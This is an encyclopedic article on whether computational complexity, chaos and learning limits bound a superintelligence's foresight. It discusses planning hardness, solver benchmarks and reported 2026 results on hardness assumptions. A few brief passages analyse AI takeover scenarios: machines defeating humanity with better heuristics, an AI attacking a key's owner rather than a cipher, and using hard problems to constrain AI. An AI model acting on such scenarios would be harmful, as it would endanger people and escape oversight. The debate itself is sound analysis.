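# Computational complexity, irreducibility and the limits of superintelligent foresight

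## What the claim says and the concepts it uses

Computational complexity theory studies how the time, memory and other resources needed to solve a problem grow with its size. Its results give strong evidence that many ordinary tasks, such as scheduling, routing and planning against an opponent, have no method that is both exact and fast on every input. Physics and statistics show other limits: in some systems small measurement errors grow until a forecast is worthless, and data cannot support any prediction without assumptions. Writers on artificial intelligence have used these results to argue about superintelligence, meaning a reasoner, usually an AI system, far better than the best humans or human organisations at nearly all cognitive tasks. They disagree about its foresight, or how well it could predict what will happen and find plans that bring about or prevent chosen outcomes.

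### The claim and the two questions inside it

The strongest form of the claim is that some planning and prediction tasks need more computation than any physical machine could perform, or finer measurement than any instrument could make, so there is a limit to how much greater intelligence can help with them. In *Universal Limits on Intelligence*, the newsletter writer reggieraye holds that such limits apply to both evolved and engineered minds. A superintelligence might search with better heuristics (methods that usually work well but carry no guarantee), but the search would stay in the same class of difficulty. Toby Walsh makes a more guarded version of the claim in *The Singularity May Never Be Near* (2016). He concedes that much of complexity theory concerns the worst case and that AI programs rely on heuristics, but adds that there are limits to how good heuristics can be.

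Some researchers who expect AI to go far beyond human level accept the premise. Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) call superintelligence "neither omniscient nor omnipotent" in *From AGI to ASI*, a report largely from Google DeepMind, but warn that the known limits rarely settle whether a specific feat, such as curing ageing or simulating a human brain, is possible. Adams (2026), in *"Intelligence" is not a technical term. Hardness is*, puts more weight on complexity theory because computational hardness has a technical definition and intelligence does not.

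Sceptics infer that a superintelligence would face the same limits as humans and so would change or endanger much less than many people expect. Critics reply, in the essay *Complexity no Bar to AI* and elsewhere, that the theorems apply to exact and fully general solvers, so a superintelligence could still gain large advantages from approximation, better heuristics, more hardware or changing the problem itself.

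The debate often merges the question of whether a superintelligence has computational limits with the question of whether it could far outperform humans. Such limits may matter little to the second question. If a human dispatcher plans delivery routes 10 percent longer than the best possible and a machine plans routes 3 percent longer, the machine's routes are better even though neither can find the optimum. The complexity theorist Scott Aaronson, in *P ?= NP* (2017), applies the same reasoning to conflict, arguing that to defeat humanity, machines would only need imperfect heuristics that are better than the imperfect ones evolution gave people. A limit removes the machine's advantage only where humans already perform close to that limit, as in calling fair coin tosses, where nobody can be right more than half the time on average.

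The other question is whether a superintelligence could guarantee protection against every catastrophe. A single exception breaks such a guarantee. A defender who closes 9,999 of 10,000 routes to a disaster has done very well but has not guaranteed protection, and the remaining route may well be the one that was hardest to find. A statement about the hardest cases is therefore directly relevant to this question.

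A comment under the forum post *10 quick takes about AGI* shows how easily people slide from one question to the other. The commenter grants that some ciphers may defeat even a superintelligence, but doubts that this would matter, because the machine could attack the owner of the key instead. That is a reasonable reply about the machine's power. For the owner, it is bad news of the second kind, because the protection fails even though the cipher is unbroken.

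### How running time grows

Complexity theorists measure a method by how its number of steps grows with the input size, n. The table compares two growth rates on a machine that performs a billion steps per second.

| n | n² steps | Time | 2ⁿ steps | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 100 | 0.1 microseconds | 1,024 | 1 microsecond |
| 50 | 2,500 | 2.5 microseconds | about 1.1 × 10¹⁵ | 13 days |
| 100 | 10,000 | 10 microseconds | about 1.3 × 10³⁰ | 40 trillion years |

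Faster hardware does little for methods whose running time grows exponentially. In the same running time, a machine a million times faster could raise the largest solvable problem size, n, from 100 to 100,000 for a method that takes n² steps, but only to about 120 for one that takes 2ⁿ steps. Genewein and colleagues estimate that effective compute, which combines better chips, more spending and more efficient algorithms, grows about tenfold a year. If all of that growth went into running a 2ⁿ method, the largest solvable n would rise by about three each year.

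Theorists call a method efficient if it runs in polynomial time, which means that its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the input size n. This convention can label the slower of two methods efficient. *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* (Aaronson 2011) gives the example of a method taking 1.00000001ⁿ steps, which counts as exponential but would be faster than a polynomial one taking n¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ steps at any size anyone will ever meet. Such cases are rare in practice, since most of the polynomial-time problems people care about need roughly n, n² or n³ steps. The convention also has the advantage of not depending on the make of the computer.

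Statements in complexity theory are usually asymptotic, meaning they describe growth as the input size n increases without limit. A proof that some problem takes exponential time would not by itself establish how much time it takes at n = 1,000. It would also omit constant factors, so two reasoners under the same asymptotic bound can still differ a thousandfold in speed.

### The classes of problems

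P is the class of yes-or-no problems that a computer can solve in polynomial time. An example is whether the members of a club can all pair off so that everyone's partner is a friend. Computers can solve this quickly even for very large clubs.

NP contains the problems whose "yes" answers have short proofs that a computer can check quickly. In *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026), a post on the blog Computational Complexity, Lance Fortnow gives the example of deciding whether Facebook contains 300 users who are all friends with one another. Anyone who has such a group can prove it by checking 44,850 pairs. But even 1,000 users form more than 10²⁶⁰ different groups of 300, and for the general problem, where the network and the group can be any size, nobody knows a method of finding such a group that is significantly faster than trying the groups. Every problem in P is also in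 NP, and the P versus NP question is whether the two classes are equal.

For problems in coNP, "no" answers have short proofs. The reversed Facebook question, for example, asks whether the network is free of such groups, and one group of 300 proves that the answer is "no". No one knows a general way to give a short proof of a "yes", although some networks are easy. If no user has as many as 299 friends, the answer must be "yes". Many assurances of safety have this form, because a single counterexample refutes them but nothing comparably short establishes them.

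A reduction translates one problem into another, so that a solver for the second also solves the first. One example translates the problem of colouring a map red, green and blue, so that no neighbouring countries match, into a logical formula. Each country has three true-or-false variables, one per colour, and the formula requires that every country has at least one colour and that no two neighbours share one. A map of 50 countries becomes a formula with 150 variables, and some setting of the variables makes the formula true exactly when the map has a valid colouring.

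An NP problem is NP-complete if every other problem in NP reduces to it. Stephen Cook and Leonid Levin proved in the early 1970s that deciding whether a logical formula can be satisfied is NP-complete, and according to Fortnow, tens of thousands of equivalent problems are now known. A fast method for any one of them would give a fast method for all of them. A problem is NP-hard if it is at least as hard as these, whether or not it is in NP.

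PSPACE contains the problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. Deciding who wins from a given chess position is PSPACE-complete when the board is n by n and the number of moves is limited. A win for White has no obvious short proof, because White needs an answer to every line of play that Black might choose. Chess and other planning against an opponent who reacts might therefore stay hard even if P equalled NP.

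The class #P (pronounced "sharp-P") consists of problems that ask for the number of solutions. Deciding whether the club can pair off is easy, but Leslie Valiant proved that counting the ways to do it is #P-complete. Counting matters for foresight because finding an exact probability often means counting outcomes. If a machine has 100 switches, each on or off with equal chance, the probability that it fails is the number of settings that make it fail divided by 2¹⁰⁰.

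The belief that these classes differ rests mostly on conjecture. P versus NP was still open when Fortnow wrote on 3 December 2026, and he expects no proof in his lifetime. Aaronson puts his confidence that P ≠ NP at 96 percent in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026). Nobody has proved even that PSPACE is larger than P, and according to Computational Complexity's *VP ≠ VNP* (2026), the same is true of #P. Chess on an n by n board with no limit on game length is an exception, because optimal play provably takes exponential time.

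P ≠ NP is also a statement about conventional digital computers, so it does not strictly cover reggieraye's "every possible reasoner". Covering every reasoner requires the further conjecture that no physical device can solve NP-complete problems efficiently. In *NP-complete Problems and Physical Reality*, Aaronson (2005) considered candidates ranging from soap bubbles to quantum computers and time travel, and believed that none of them would solve these problems efficiently.

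Undecidability is a stronger barrier than any of these, and it is proven. No program can tell, for every program, whether it will eventually stop. For example, a program might test 1, 3, 5 and so on until it finds an odd number equal to the sum of its smaller divisors. It stops only if such a number exists, and running it can never show that it will run for ever. Whether a program stops within a million steps is decidable, however, because one can run it for that many steps and see. Aaronson makes the same point about mathematics with an example from Kurt Gödel. No mechanical procedure can decide whether an arbitrary statement has a proof, but a computer could in principle check all 2¹⁰⁰⁰ strings of 1,000 binary symbols for a proof of that length, although the universe would decay before it finished. Plans with a finite horizon mostly face this second kind of obstacle, where the answer exists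 but would take too long to compute.

### Worst cases, typical cases and approximate answers

Worst-case hardness is how hard a problem is on its hardest inputs, while average-case hardness is how hard it is on inputs drawn at random from a stated source. The two can differ widely. Quicksort, a common sorting method, needs about 25 million comparisons to sort a million items in random order, but its simplest version needs about 500 billion if the items arrive in the worst order. Programmers still use it because bad orders seldom occur by accident. However, an adversary can cause the worst case deliberately. *Complexity no Bar to AI* mentions that attackers can stall a server by feeding it the bad orders.

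Worst-case hardness also doesn't determine how hard any single input is. *10 quick takes about AGI* notes that, if P ≠ NP, NP-hardness rules out a fast method that handles arbitrary instances, but a particular instance may have some regularity that reveals the answer. How often real instances have such regularity is an empirical question. Aaronson notes in the 2017 survey that all of cryptography depends on problems whose instances lack it. He also suspects that heuristics seem more successful than they are because people never attempt the searches they regard as hopeless. In *My responses to GASARCH's P vs. NP poll*, he makes the related observation that demanding the optimal solution tends to lead straight to the hard instances.

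Giving up that demand often helps. An approximation is an answer guaranteed to lie within a stated distance of the best one. Suppose an organiser wants to split a group of people between two rooms so as to separate as many pairs of enemies as possible. Finding the best split is NP-hard, but the organiser can place people one at a time, each in the room that holds fewer of their enemies. Each placement separates the new person from at least half of their enemies who have already been placed, so the final split separates at least half of all hostile pairs. Since even the best split can't separate more than all of them, the result is always at least half as good as the optimum.

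Approximation can be hard too. Mathematicians had long suspected that this room problem and many others have a threshold beyond which even a slightly better guarantee is NP-hard to achieve. In October 2026 OpenAI released a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which implies such thresholds. *Talk by Dana Moshkovitz* (Aaronson, 2026) describes the result and the experts' work to understand it. These thresholds also concern the worst case, so a heuristic may do much better on the inputs that arise in practice.

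### Four sources of limits

Foresight can fail because it requires too much computation, but also for other reasons. More computing power can help with the problems in the first two rows below, and more data with those in the last two.

| Source of the limit | Small example | More computing power | More data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Too much computation | Finding the best of 2¹⁰⁰ plans whose values follow from known rules | Helps, but each doubling of speed adds only one to n | No help: the problem is already fully specified |
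| No shortcut | Finding a late row of Rule 30, a simple rule for updating black and white cells | Runs the steps faster, without reducing their number | No help: the rule and the first row are known exactly |
| No assumption-free learning | Guessing the eighth entry of an arbitrary yes-or-no list from the first seven | No help | Helps: seeing the eighth entry settles it |
| Too little information about the present state | Saying which way a pencil balanced on its tip will fall | No help once the calculation is accurate | Helps, often slowly, as measurements become finer |

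The second row is a case of what Stephen Wolfram called computational irreducibility, which means that nobody can find the outcome with substantially less computation than running the process step by step. The difficulty is computing the end of a single history before the system reaches it, whereas in the first row it is searching an enormous set of plans.

The third row concerns learning. A list of eight yes-or-no entries can take 256 forms. After a learner has seen seven entries, two forms remain, and they differ in the eighth. Without an assumption about which lists are likelier, every learner therefore does equally well on average. Real problems have structure, and a learner that assumes the right structure can do far better than chance. *Computational irreducibility and the limits of optimization*, a research note that compares several of these limits, adds that learning theory sets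 a minimum number of examples for any given range of hypotheses. A smarter learner still needs at least that many examples, but narrowing the range of hypotheses can lower the minimum.

The pencil in the fourth row obeys simple laws, and a pocket computer could calculate its fall if it had the initial tilt, but that tilt is too small to measure. Chaotic systems such as the atmosphere have the same problem on a larger scale, so the research note classes the limit on weather forecasts as physical rather than algorithmic.

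Genewein and colleagues list further limits that restrict action more than prediction, including the speed of light and the energy needed to build things. Another limit on their list also affects prediction. Where no simulation is precise enough, as may be true of organisms or economies, a reasoner has to run the experiment in the world and wait for it to finish.

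## Planning and routing problems that are hard in theory and often solved in practice

A planner searches for actions that lead from the current situation to a goal. Complexity theorists have worked out how hard several kinds of planning are in the worst case.

| Kind of planning | Complexity | Fast exact method for every input |
|---|---|---|
| Chance outcomes, every state listed and visible | P-complete | Exists |
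| Certain outcomes, world described by a list of facts | PSPACE-complete | None if P ≠ PSPACE |
| Chance outcomes, partial view, limited number of steps | PSPACE-complete | None if P ≠ PSPACE |
| The same, with two or more agents who see different things | NEXP-complete | None (proved) |
| Chance outcomes, partial view, unlimited number of steps | Undecidable | None at any speed (proved) |

### Why planning is hard in the worst case

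STRIPS, a planning language from the early 1970s, describes the world as a list of facts that are each true or false. An action has preconditions, which must hold before the planner can use it, and effects, which make some facts true or false. Tom Bylander proved in 1994 that deciding whether any plan reaches the goal is PSPACE-complete. Much of the difficulty comes from the length of plans. If n facts are the digits of a binary counter and the only actions add one to it, getting from all zeros to all ones takes 2ⁿ − 1 steps, or about 10¹⁵ for 50 facts. The hardness proof uses STRIPS to imitate any computer with a limited memory, with one fact for each possible content of each memory cell and one action for each move the machine can make. A plan exists exactly when the machine answers "yes", so a fast planner could solve every problem in PSPACE quickly.

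When outcomes are partly random but the agent sees the full state, a planner can find the best action in each state by working backwards from the last step, in time polynomial in the number of states. Christos Papadimitriou and John Tsitsiklis proved in 1987 that the problem becomes PSPACE-complete if the agent sees only part of the state. In their construction, one of the conditions in a logical formula is picked at random and hidden from the agent. The variables are then set one at a time, alternately by the agent and at random, and the agent wins if the hidden condition comes out true. Since the agent doesn't know which condition was picked, it can be sure of winning only if it can make all of them true however the random variables are set. Deciding whether it can do that is itself PSPACE-complete.

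Bernstein, Zilberstein and Immerman (2013), in *The Complexity of Decentralized Control of Markov Decision Processes*, studied planning problems in which the plan is split between agents who each see something different and cannot talk freely, such as two robots pushing one box. They proved that this problem is NEXP-complete. NEXP contains the problems whose "yes" answers have proofs of at most exponential length. Theorists have proved that NEXP is larger than P, so the absence of a fast method for this problem is proven rather than conjectured.

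In the proof by Bernstein and colleagues, two agents are each shown a random position in a huge grid and must name a tile for it without seeing the other's position. They lose a point if they name different tiles for the same position, or clashing tiles for neighbouring ones. They can be certain of losing nothing only if they agree beforehand on a valid tiling of the whole grid. Eighty coin flips are enough to pick two positions in a grid of a trillion squares, so a problem with a short description can require an enormous plan. A single agent can choose its best action separately for each history of observations, because it will know which history has occurred. With two agents, the choices can't be made separately, because the best action for one depends on what the other would do after every history it might have seen. Bernstein and colleagues expect exact methods to need doubly exponential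 time, meaning that the exponent itself grows exponentially.

No program can solve every planning problem with a partial view and no limit on the number of steps, even with unlimited computing time. Omid Madani, Steve Hanks and Anne Condon proved this in 1999, building on an older result about machines that respond to commands by moving at random between hidden states. According to that result, no program can decide, for every such machine, whether some sequence of commands brings it to a target state with probability above one half. A deadline removes this obstacle. Accepting a small error also removes it when later rewards count for less, because the planner can then ignore the distant future.

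### The argument from hardness to weak AI

*Complexity no Bar to AI* quotes posts in which the computer scientist and novelist Ramez Naam used the growth of running times to argue against a sudden leap to superintelligence. His main example was chemistry, where simulating molecules is still hard even though computing power per dollar has grown by a factor of trillions since the 1950s. Even the fastest and least accurate methods need about n² steps. If designing a mind were also an n² problem, an AI twice as capable as the team that built it could design a successor only about 1.4 times as capable as the team, or 70 percent as capable as the AI itself, so improvement would gradually stop.

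Gwern Branwen objects in the essay that the AI could copy itself and get a successor 100 percent as capable. Naam also assumes that the supply of computing power is fixed and that the difficulty of designing intelligence grows as n², though nobody has measured how it grows.

Computational hardness can't be what separates the tasks that machines win from the tasks that people keep, because chess and Go are computationally hard too, as Branwen points out. He was responding to Nathan Myhrvold, a former chief technology officer of Microsoft, who wrote that some mathematical problems will always be difficult or impossible for computers, so people who work on them need not fear for their jobs. Myhrvold contrasted these problems with chess and Go, where machines had already won. But mathematicians couldn't make a living by solving problems that no computer can solve, unless brains can do what computers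 can't. Machines have also since become good at mathematics. Fortnow (2026), in *Another Step Towards Optiland*, admits that in 2022 he failed to imagine that AI models would soon find proofs themselves and not just fill in the details of his.

Adams treats computational hardness as a source of safety. Cryptographers protect messages by forcing an attacker to solve a hard problem, and Adams would use hard problems to constrain AI in the same way. Even without such deliberate obstacles, Adams expects naturally occurring problems to limit an AI much as they limit people. Adams argues that anyone who wants to ban AI research should first offer a formal argument as rigorous as complexity theory.

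The cryptographic half of Adams's argument is sound, because people who generate keys choose hard instances on purpose, but attackers can bypass the encryption. According to Branwen, the documents that Edward Snowden leaked show the US National Security Agency intercepting computers in the post, tapping cables and stealing keys, all without breaking the mathematics. The other half depends on natural problems being hard instances, and Adams's own examples support that poorly. Computers handle all three well in practice: finding the shortest round trip, satisfying a logical formula and packing a bag with the most valuable items. For the bag, a polynomial-time method comes within any chosen percentage of the best packing.

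Branwen sets out every step the sceptics' argument needs. The argument assumes that most important tasks are NP-hard or worse, and that agents can solve such tasks only at small sizes, so the best agent solves only slightly larger ones than its rivals. It also assumes that solving slightly larger problems brings only slightly larger rewards, that these rewards have only slight long-term effects, and that many AIs together would still change little. Branwen considers each step up to the long-term effects questionable or false, and adds that a large number of AIs could matter even if none of them solved larger problems. Several of these steps can now be tested against measured results.

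### Routes, formulas and proteins

The travelling salesman problem is to find the shortest round trip through a set of places. It is NP-hard, and 60 cities allow nearly 10⁸⁰ trips. Yet the University of Waterloo's *Optimal 85,900-Point Tour* describes an exact solution for 85,900 points, which came from a chip-design problem at Bell Laboratories. The program Concorde computed the solution in 2005 and 2006, and Applegate, Bixby and colleagues (2008) certified it in *Certification of an optimal TSP tour through 85,900 cities*.

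Concorde can prove a tour optimal without listing the alternatives. It first solves an easier problem in which a tour may use fractions of a link, such as half of the road from A to B, as long as the fractions at every stop add up to two. Every real tour satisfies these relaxed rules, so none can be shorter than the relaxed optimum. The program then adds more rules that all real tours obey, which raises this lower bound. When the bound stops rising, the program splits the problem into tours that use a certain link and tours that don't, and bounds each group separately. Once the bound reaches the length of a known tour, that tour must be optimal.

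For larger problems, the same method limits how much the best known tour could still be improved. The University of Waterloo's *World TSP* covers 1,904,711 towns, villages and research bases. Its best tour, which Yuichi Nagata found in October 2025, is about 7.5 million kilometres long and at most 0.0471 percent longer than the optimum. Nautilus' *One-Way Salesman Finds Fast Path Home* describes a long-known theoretical guarantee of a route at most 1.5 times as long as the optimum, which allows an excess about a thousand times larger.

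Satisfiability, the problem of making a logical formula true, is also hard in theory but often solved in practice. Most modern solvers use clause learning. They set a variable, follow the consequences and, on reaching a contradiction, record the combination of choices that caused it so that the search never repeats it. Planners can use these solvers because STRIPS planning with a fixed number of time steps can be written as a satisfiability problem, with a variable for every fact and every action at each step. *Complexity no Bar to AI* cites experiments from 2012 by Jussi Rintanen, including an airport problem with 13,840 actions. His planner proved that 65 steps were too few and found a plan with 85, using a formula of 1.46 million variables and about 142 million clauses. The counter that makes STRIPS look hopeless is different because it needs an astronomically long plan.

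Protein folding was another of Naam's examples of exponential difficulty. Computer scientists have proved that finding a chain's lowest-energy shape is NP-hard in simplified models. But the theorem covers arbitrary chains, whereas evolution favours chains that fold quickly and reliably. AlphaFold 2, a neural network from DeepMind, learned from structures that laboratories had measured and from related sequences in other species. In a blind test in 2020, it predicted about two thirds of the target structures roughly as accurately as experiments do. It is less accurate for proteins with few known relatives, and a single predicted structure is a poor description of a protein that has no fixed shape. AlphaFold 2 can predict the shapes of most natural proteins, but it is not a general method for finding a chain's lowest-energy shape.

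Genewein and colleagues conclude that negative results from complexity theory "may be quite vacuous" in practice. No superintelligence will play provably perfect chess, but that hardly matters when excellent play takes little compute. Complexity would impose a practical limit only on problems that are hard to solve exactly and also have no good approximation. They consider the theory of such problems much less developed, although the proofs of 2026 have added to it. They also suspect that for many problems the only way to learn how good an approximation can be is to find it and run it. If so, neither optimists nor sceptics can say in advance whether a good one exists.

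### Faster solvers and more hardware

These results refute the claim that agents can solve hard problems only at small sizes. They don't show whether a superintelligence would solve much larger problems than existing software does. Branwen argues that complexity classes ignore constant factors, and that a powerful agent could also acquire thousands or millions of times more hardware.

How much faster hardware helps depends on how quickly the solving time grows with n. A million-fold gain in speed adds only 20 to the largest solvable n if the time grows as 2ⁿ, but 145 if it grows as 1.1ⁿ and almost 1,400 if it grows as 1.01ⁿ. Faster hardware therefore helps most after someone has found a method that lowers the growth rate.

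Competition results suggest that extra hardware alone helps little on hard formulas. SAtRes' *Our FLoC 2026* (2026), a report by a research group in Karlsruhe, gives the results of that year's international contest for satisfiability solvers. The best program on one processor core solved 276 inputs when allowed 5,000 seconds for each. The best on 32 cores solved 300 when allowed 1,000 seconds each, and an 800-core system solved 301 when allowed 200 seconds each. The 800-core system had 32 times as much processor time per input as the single core but solved only 9 percent more. The comparison is rough, because the programs differ and cores working in parallel duplicate some effort.

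Better methods have done more. The University of Waterloo's *korea81998 Computation* lists several large tours through real road networks that researchers have solved exactly.

| Tour | Stops | Solved | Subproblems in the search | Processor time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK pubs | 49,687 | 2018 | 557,271 | 250 years |
| Dutch monuments | 57,912 | 2021 | 386,025 | 97 years |
| Japanese stores | 40,426 | 2024 | 113,651 | 43 years |
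| South Korean bars | 81,998 | 2025 | 2,121 | 44 years |

The Korean tour has the most stops and by far the smallest search. The team spent more effort on raising the lower bound before splitting the problem, and on choosing each split. They wonder whether they were lucky with this one example, but they can't run enough trials to find out.

Another of Branwen's replies is that giving up generality can bring still larger gains. In *The Case for Automated Hyperspecialization*, Green, Le Goues and Brown (2026) asked an AI coding agent to write specialised solvers for 189 families of formulas. The formulas in each family had a common origin, such as a circuit-checking task or a puzzle. Each solver cost $37 on average. On formulas the agent had not seen, and counting the time to check the answers, the specialists' scores were on average five times better than those of the best past competition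 winner for each family. The team also assembled more than a hundred specialists into a general solver, which won the SAT track of the 2026 competition, although another program won overall.

The specialist solvers used only known algorithms, and did better because they matched them to structure that general solvers overlook. One recognises formulas about placing rooks on a chessboard and immediately proves that they require more rooks than the rows can hold. For formulas built from odd-or-even conditions, clause learning can need exponentially long proofs, while eliminating variables as in school algebra takes polynomial time. On one family of this general kind, the specialist's score was about 323,000 times better.

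AI-written improvements to general solvers have been much smaller. In *Autonomous Code Evolution Meets NP-Completeness*, Yu, Liang and colleagues (2025) built SATLUTION, a system in which AI agents rewrote entire solvers over 70 rounds. The agents started from five 2024 solvers and got feedback only on that year's problems. Their best program solved 347 of the 2025 problems, while that year's winner solved 334 on the same machines. Yu and colleagues present this as a victory over human design, but according to Green and colleagues, the 2025 winner's developers had also used language models.

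Agents can also write solvers from scratch. *LLM2SMT* (Janota and Olšák, March 2026) described a solver for formulas about equality that had no human-written code. It was competitive on standard tests but could not produce full proofs for all its "no" answers. By September, *Vibe-Coded and Tuned* (2026) reported an AI-written solver for linear arithmetic that outperformed the 2026 competition winner in its category.

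The sceptics' claim that the best agent is only slightly ahead is roughly right for general solvers, because decades of human work have already used up the easier improvements. It is badly wrong for problems with structure that nobody has exploited. A superintelligence would presumably be better than today's agents at finding such structure, but nobody knows how much is left to find.

Randomised methods, which Branwen also mentions, offer less. If a random test misses a fault half the time, the chance that 100 independent runs all miss it is about 1 in 10³⁰. But most theorists believe that random choices never speed up a computation by more than a polynomial factor, and in that case they can't make NP-hard problems tractable. Even a theoretical breakthrough may not help in practice. In 2026 an algorithm refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a conjecture about how slow satisfiability solvers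 must be, but Fortnow predicts that the algorithm will never beat clause learning.

### Small advantages that add up

A slightly better solution can still bring a large reward when competitors are close. Branwen compares Magnus Carlsen, perhaps the strongest human chess player in history, at his peak rating of 2882 with a 2016 chess program rated 3358. The rating formula gives the program an expected score of 94 percent per game, from which Branwen calculates a 99.8 percent chance of winning a five-game match. The calculation ignores draws, but it shows how an edge in single games makes winning a series nearly certain.

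Branwen's business example is less convincing. A shipping firm with a profit margin of a few percent would gain a lot by cutting the last 1 or 2 percent of waste from its routes, but only if the routes contain that much waste. In the world tour, a perfect planner could save at most about 3,540 kilometres out of 7.5 million. The record tour of October 2025 was 44 metres shorter than the previous record. Vehicle routing, where a fleet with limited capacity shares the customers, looks similar on a popular set of 100 test problems. The benchmark library CVRPLib lists proven optima for 61 of them and lists most of the other 39 solutions as believed to be optimal. It has recorded no improvement to any of them since June 2021.

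Today's software already finds close to the best possible routes on well-specified problems like these, so a superintelligence could hardly improve on them. Larger gains are possible where people still plan by judgement, or where the formal problem leaves out things that matter, such as which customers will order next week. Aaronson's remark that machines need only better heuristics than ours applies most strongly to such tasks.

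The number of AI systems can also matter, even if they get no better at solving problems. Branwen imagines millions of emulated human brains running on cheap hardware, none better than a person at any hard problem. They would transform an economy by doing millions of jobs at once, even though pooling them would only slightly increase the size of problem that a single 2ⁿ search could handle.

### Where the hardness still matters

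An opponent can choose hard instances deliberately. One family of formulas that Green and colleagues used included a formula with renamed variables and reordered clauses. The agent had seen nothing like it in that family, and its specialist scored about 10,000 times worse than the standard solvers. When the team removed that formula, the specialist was ahead. The shuffling was an accident of the test data, and specialists for other families coped with shuffled formulas, but an adversary could search for changes that make a solver fail. Random formulas are also very hard because they have no hidden structure for a solver to find. Fortnow says that, except for breaking codes, we are running out of real-world problems that still need P = NP.

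Planning methods are also weaker on long plans under partial observation. With two possible observations at each step, an agent could have seen any of 1,024 histories after ten steps. Even with only two actions available, there are 2¹⁰²⁴ ways to assign an action to each history. Practical planners avoid searching through them all by considering a sample of likely futures, acting, and planning again after the next observation. This works well when later steps can repair earlier mistakes, but badly when a mistake is irreversible or when several agents must act before they can share what they have seen.

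Errors also build up over a long plan. A commenter under *10 quick takes about AGI* objects that approximate solutions bring "accumulated uncertainty". If a plan needs 1,000 independent steps to work, and each works 99.9 percent of the time, the whole plan succeeds only 37 percent of the time. Small advantages compound over a series of contests, but a planner that must avoid every failure becomes less likely to succeed with each step it adds.

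Tasks that need a guaranteed optimum still take a lot of computation, even when good answers can be found quickly. For the Korean tour, Keld Helsgaun's heuristic program found a route of about 178 days' walking within a day of receiving the data. That route turned out to be optimal, but the University of Waterloo team needed about three months and 44 years of processor time to complete the computation and prove it. The world tour still has no such proof, and its lower bound dates from 2007. Verifying a proof can also take a long time. On one family of formulas, a specialized solver from Green and colleagues scored 917 times better than standard solvers when verification time was excluded, but worse than them when it was included. Even a verified optimum holds only for the problem as stated. The Korean proof is based on estimated walking times, and a closed footpath could make a different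 tour the shortest.

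## The Exponential Time Hypothesis and other hardness assumptions settled in 2026

Most claims that a problem has no fast exact method depend on an unproven assumption, such as P ≠ NP. In 2026, AI models settled several assumptions that theorists had relied on for decades, proving some and disproving others.

| Assumption | What it says or implies | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Exponential Time Hypothesis | Satisfiability takes time exponential in the number of variables | False |
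| Unique Games Conjecture | For many optimisation problems, the best known approximation guarantees can't be improved | True |
| VP ≠ VNP | Some polynomials with a short description have no short calculation | True |
| Security of the cryptography in use | Nobody can break it in a feasible time | Weaker than believed for some algorithms |
| P ≠ NP | Some problems with easily checked answers have no fast solution | Open |

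The evidence for such assumptions is often thin. In *3SUM and APSP and ETH, Oh My!* (Computational Complexity, 2026), Bill Gasarch gives two reasons for believing P ≠ NP. Many people have looked for a fast method and failed, and a fast method for satisfiability would also solve every other problem in NP. He finds the second reason more convincing, but many assumptions lack that kind of support. One example is the belief that no method for finding three numbers that add up to zero in a list of n numbers takes many fewer than n² steps. Only 15 to 20 problems are known to be equivalent to this one, so the belief rests mainly on people's failure to find a faster method. Gasarch wrote these notes two years earlier and posted them in November 2026 because events had made them out of date.

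### The Exponential Time Hypothesis

3-SAT is the satisfiability problem for formulas in which each condition contains at most three variables, such as "A or B or not C". Trying every setting of n variables takes 2ⁿ steps. The fastest method listed in *Exponential Time Hypothesis* (Gaspers, 2019) takes about 1.307ⁿ steps, or 2^(0.386n). Decades of work had lowered the number in front of n, but the exponent was still proportional to n.

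Russell Impagliazzo and Mohan Paturi proposed the Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH) in 1999. It says that for some fixed c above zero, every algorithm for 3-SAT needs 2^(cn) steps on the hardest inputs with n variables. This is a stronger claim than P ≠ NP, which would still hold if 3-SAT took only 2^√n steps. Theorists used ETH to derive hundreds of other limits, including that no method for finding k mutual friends in a network is much better than trying every group of k.

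On 16 October 2026, an internal Claude model found an algorithm that refutes the Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH), using 14 million tokens of output and no human input, according to Anthropic's *A 2ᵒ⁽ⁿ⁾ Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026). An OpenAI model independently found another, which OpenAI announced on 26 October. Both companies produced proofs in Lean, a proof-checking program. OpenAI's proof covers a slightly slower running time that still refutes the hypothesis. Cook's *An elementary refutation of ETH* (2026) reports that a month later Noam Mazor and Rafael Pass posted an 18-page elementary proof, which they developed with help from ChatGPT.

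Apart from a polynomial factor, the new running time is 2^O(n log log n / √log n), where the O hides a constant. The exponent still grows with n, but its ratio to n shrinks towards zero, which contradicts ETH. The ratio shrinks very slowly: with base-2 logarithms and the constant ignored, it is about 4.3 / 4.5, or 0.97, at a million variables and 6.6 / 10, or 0.66, at 2¹⁰⁰ variables. It reaches the older method's 0.386 only at about 2⁵⁶⁰ variables, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe.

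### How the algorithm works

*Limits and Constants of OpenAI's Claimed ETH Refutation* (Dias and Lima, 2026) explains one version of OpenAI's algorithm in terms of switches and rules. The algorithm counts the switch settings that obey every rule. Counting is much easier when the switches can be split into groups so that no rule involves more than one group. If 100 switches split into two such groups of 50, a program can count the valid settings of each group and multiply the two counts, checking 2 × 2⁵⁰ settings instead of 2¹⁰⁰.

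Hard formulas don't split like this, so the algorithm works with a family of altered formulas, one for each value of a parameter T. The formula at T = 0 is the original, and those at certain other values of T split.

Dias and Lima's example has three switches and two rules, "1 or 2" and "2 or 3". Five of the eight settings obey both rules, but the rules share switch 2, so the formula doesn't split into independent parts. Each rule scores 1 if a setting obeys it and 0 if not, and summing the product of the two scores over all eight settings gives the count. Dias and Lima then replace switch 2, in the second rule only, with (1 − T) times switch 2 plus T times switch 3, which makes the total 5 − 2T. At T = 1 the second rule involves only switch 3, so the program can multiply two small counts, 3 × 1 = 3. The program also computes the total's slope there, which is −2. The total is linear in T,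 so its value at T = 0 is 3 + 2 = 5, the count for the original formula.

In a large formula the total follows a more complicated curve, so the program needs values and rates of change at several dial positions. It also can't cut every link between teams, so it lets some rules depend on summaries of other teams, such as how many of their switches are on, and goes through every combination of summary values. Smaller teams take less work to count but need more summaries, and using fewer dial positions means computing more rates of change. The hard part of the proof is keeping all of this work well below 2ⁿ steps. OpenAI's fastest version and Anthropic's algorithm instead combine tables of numbers along a network.

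### What the refutation leaves untouched

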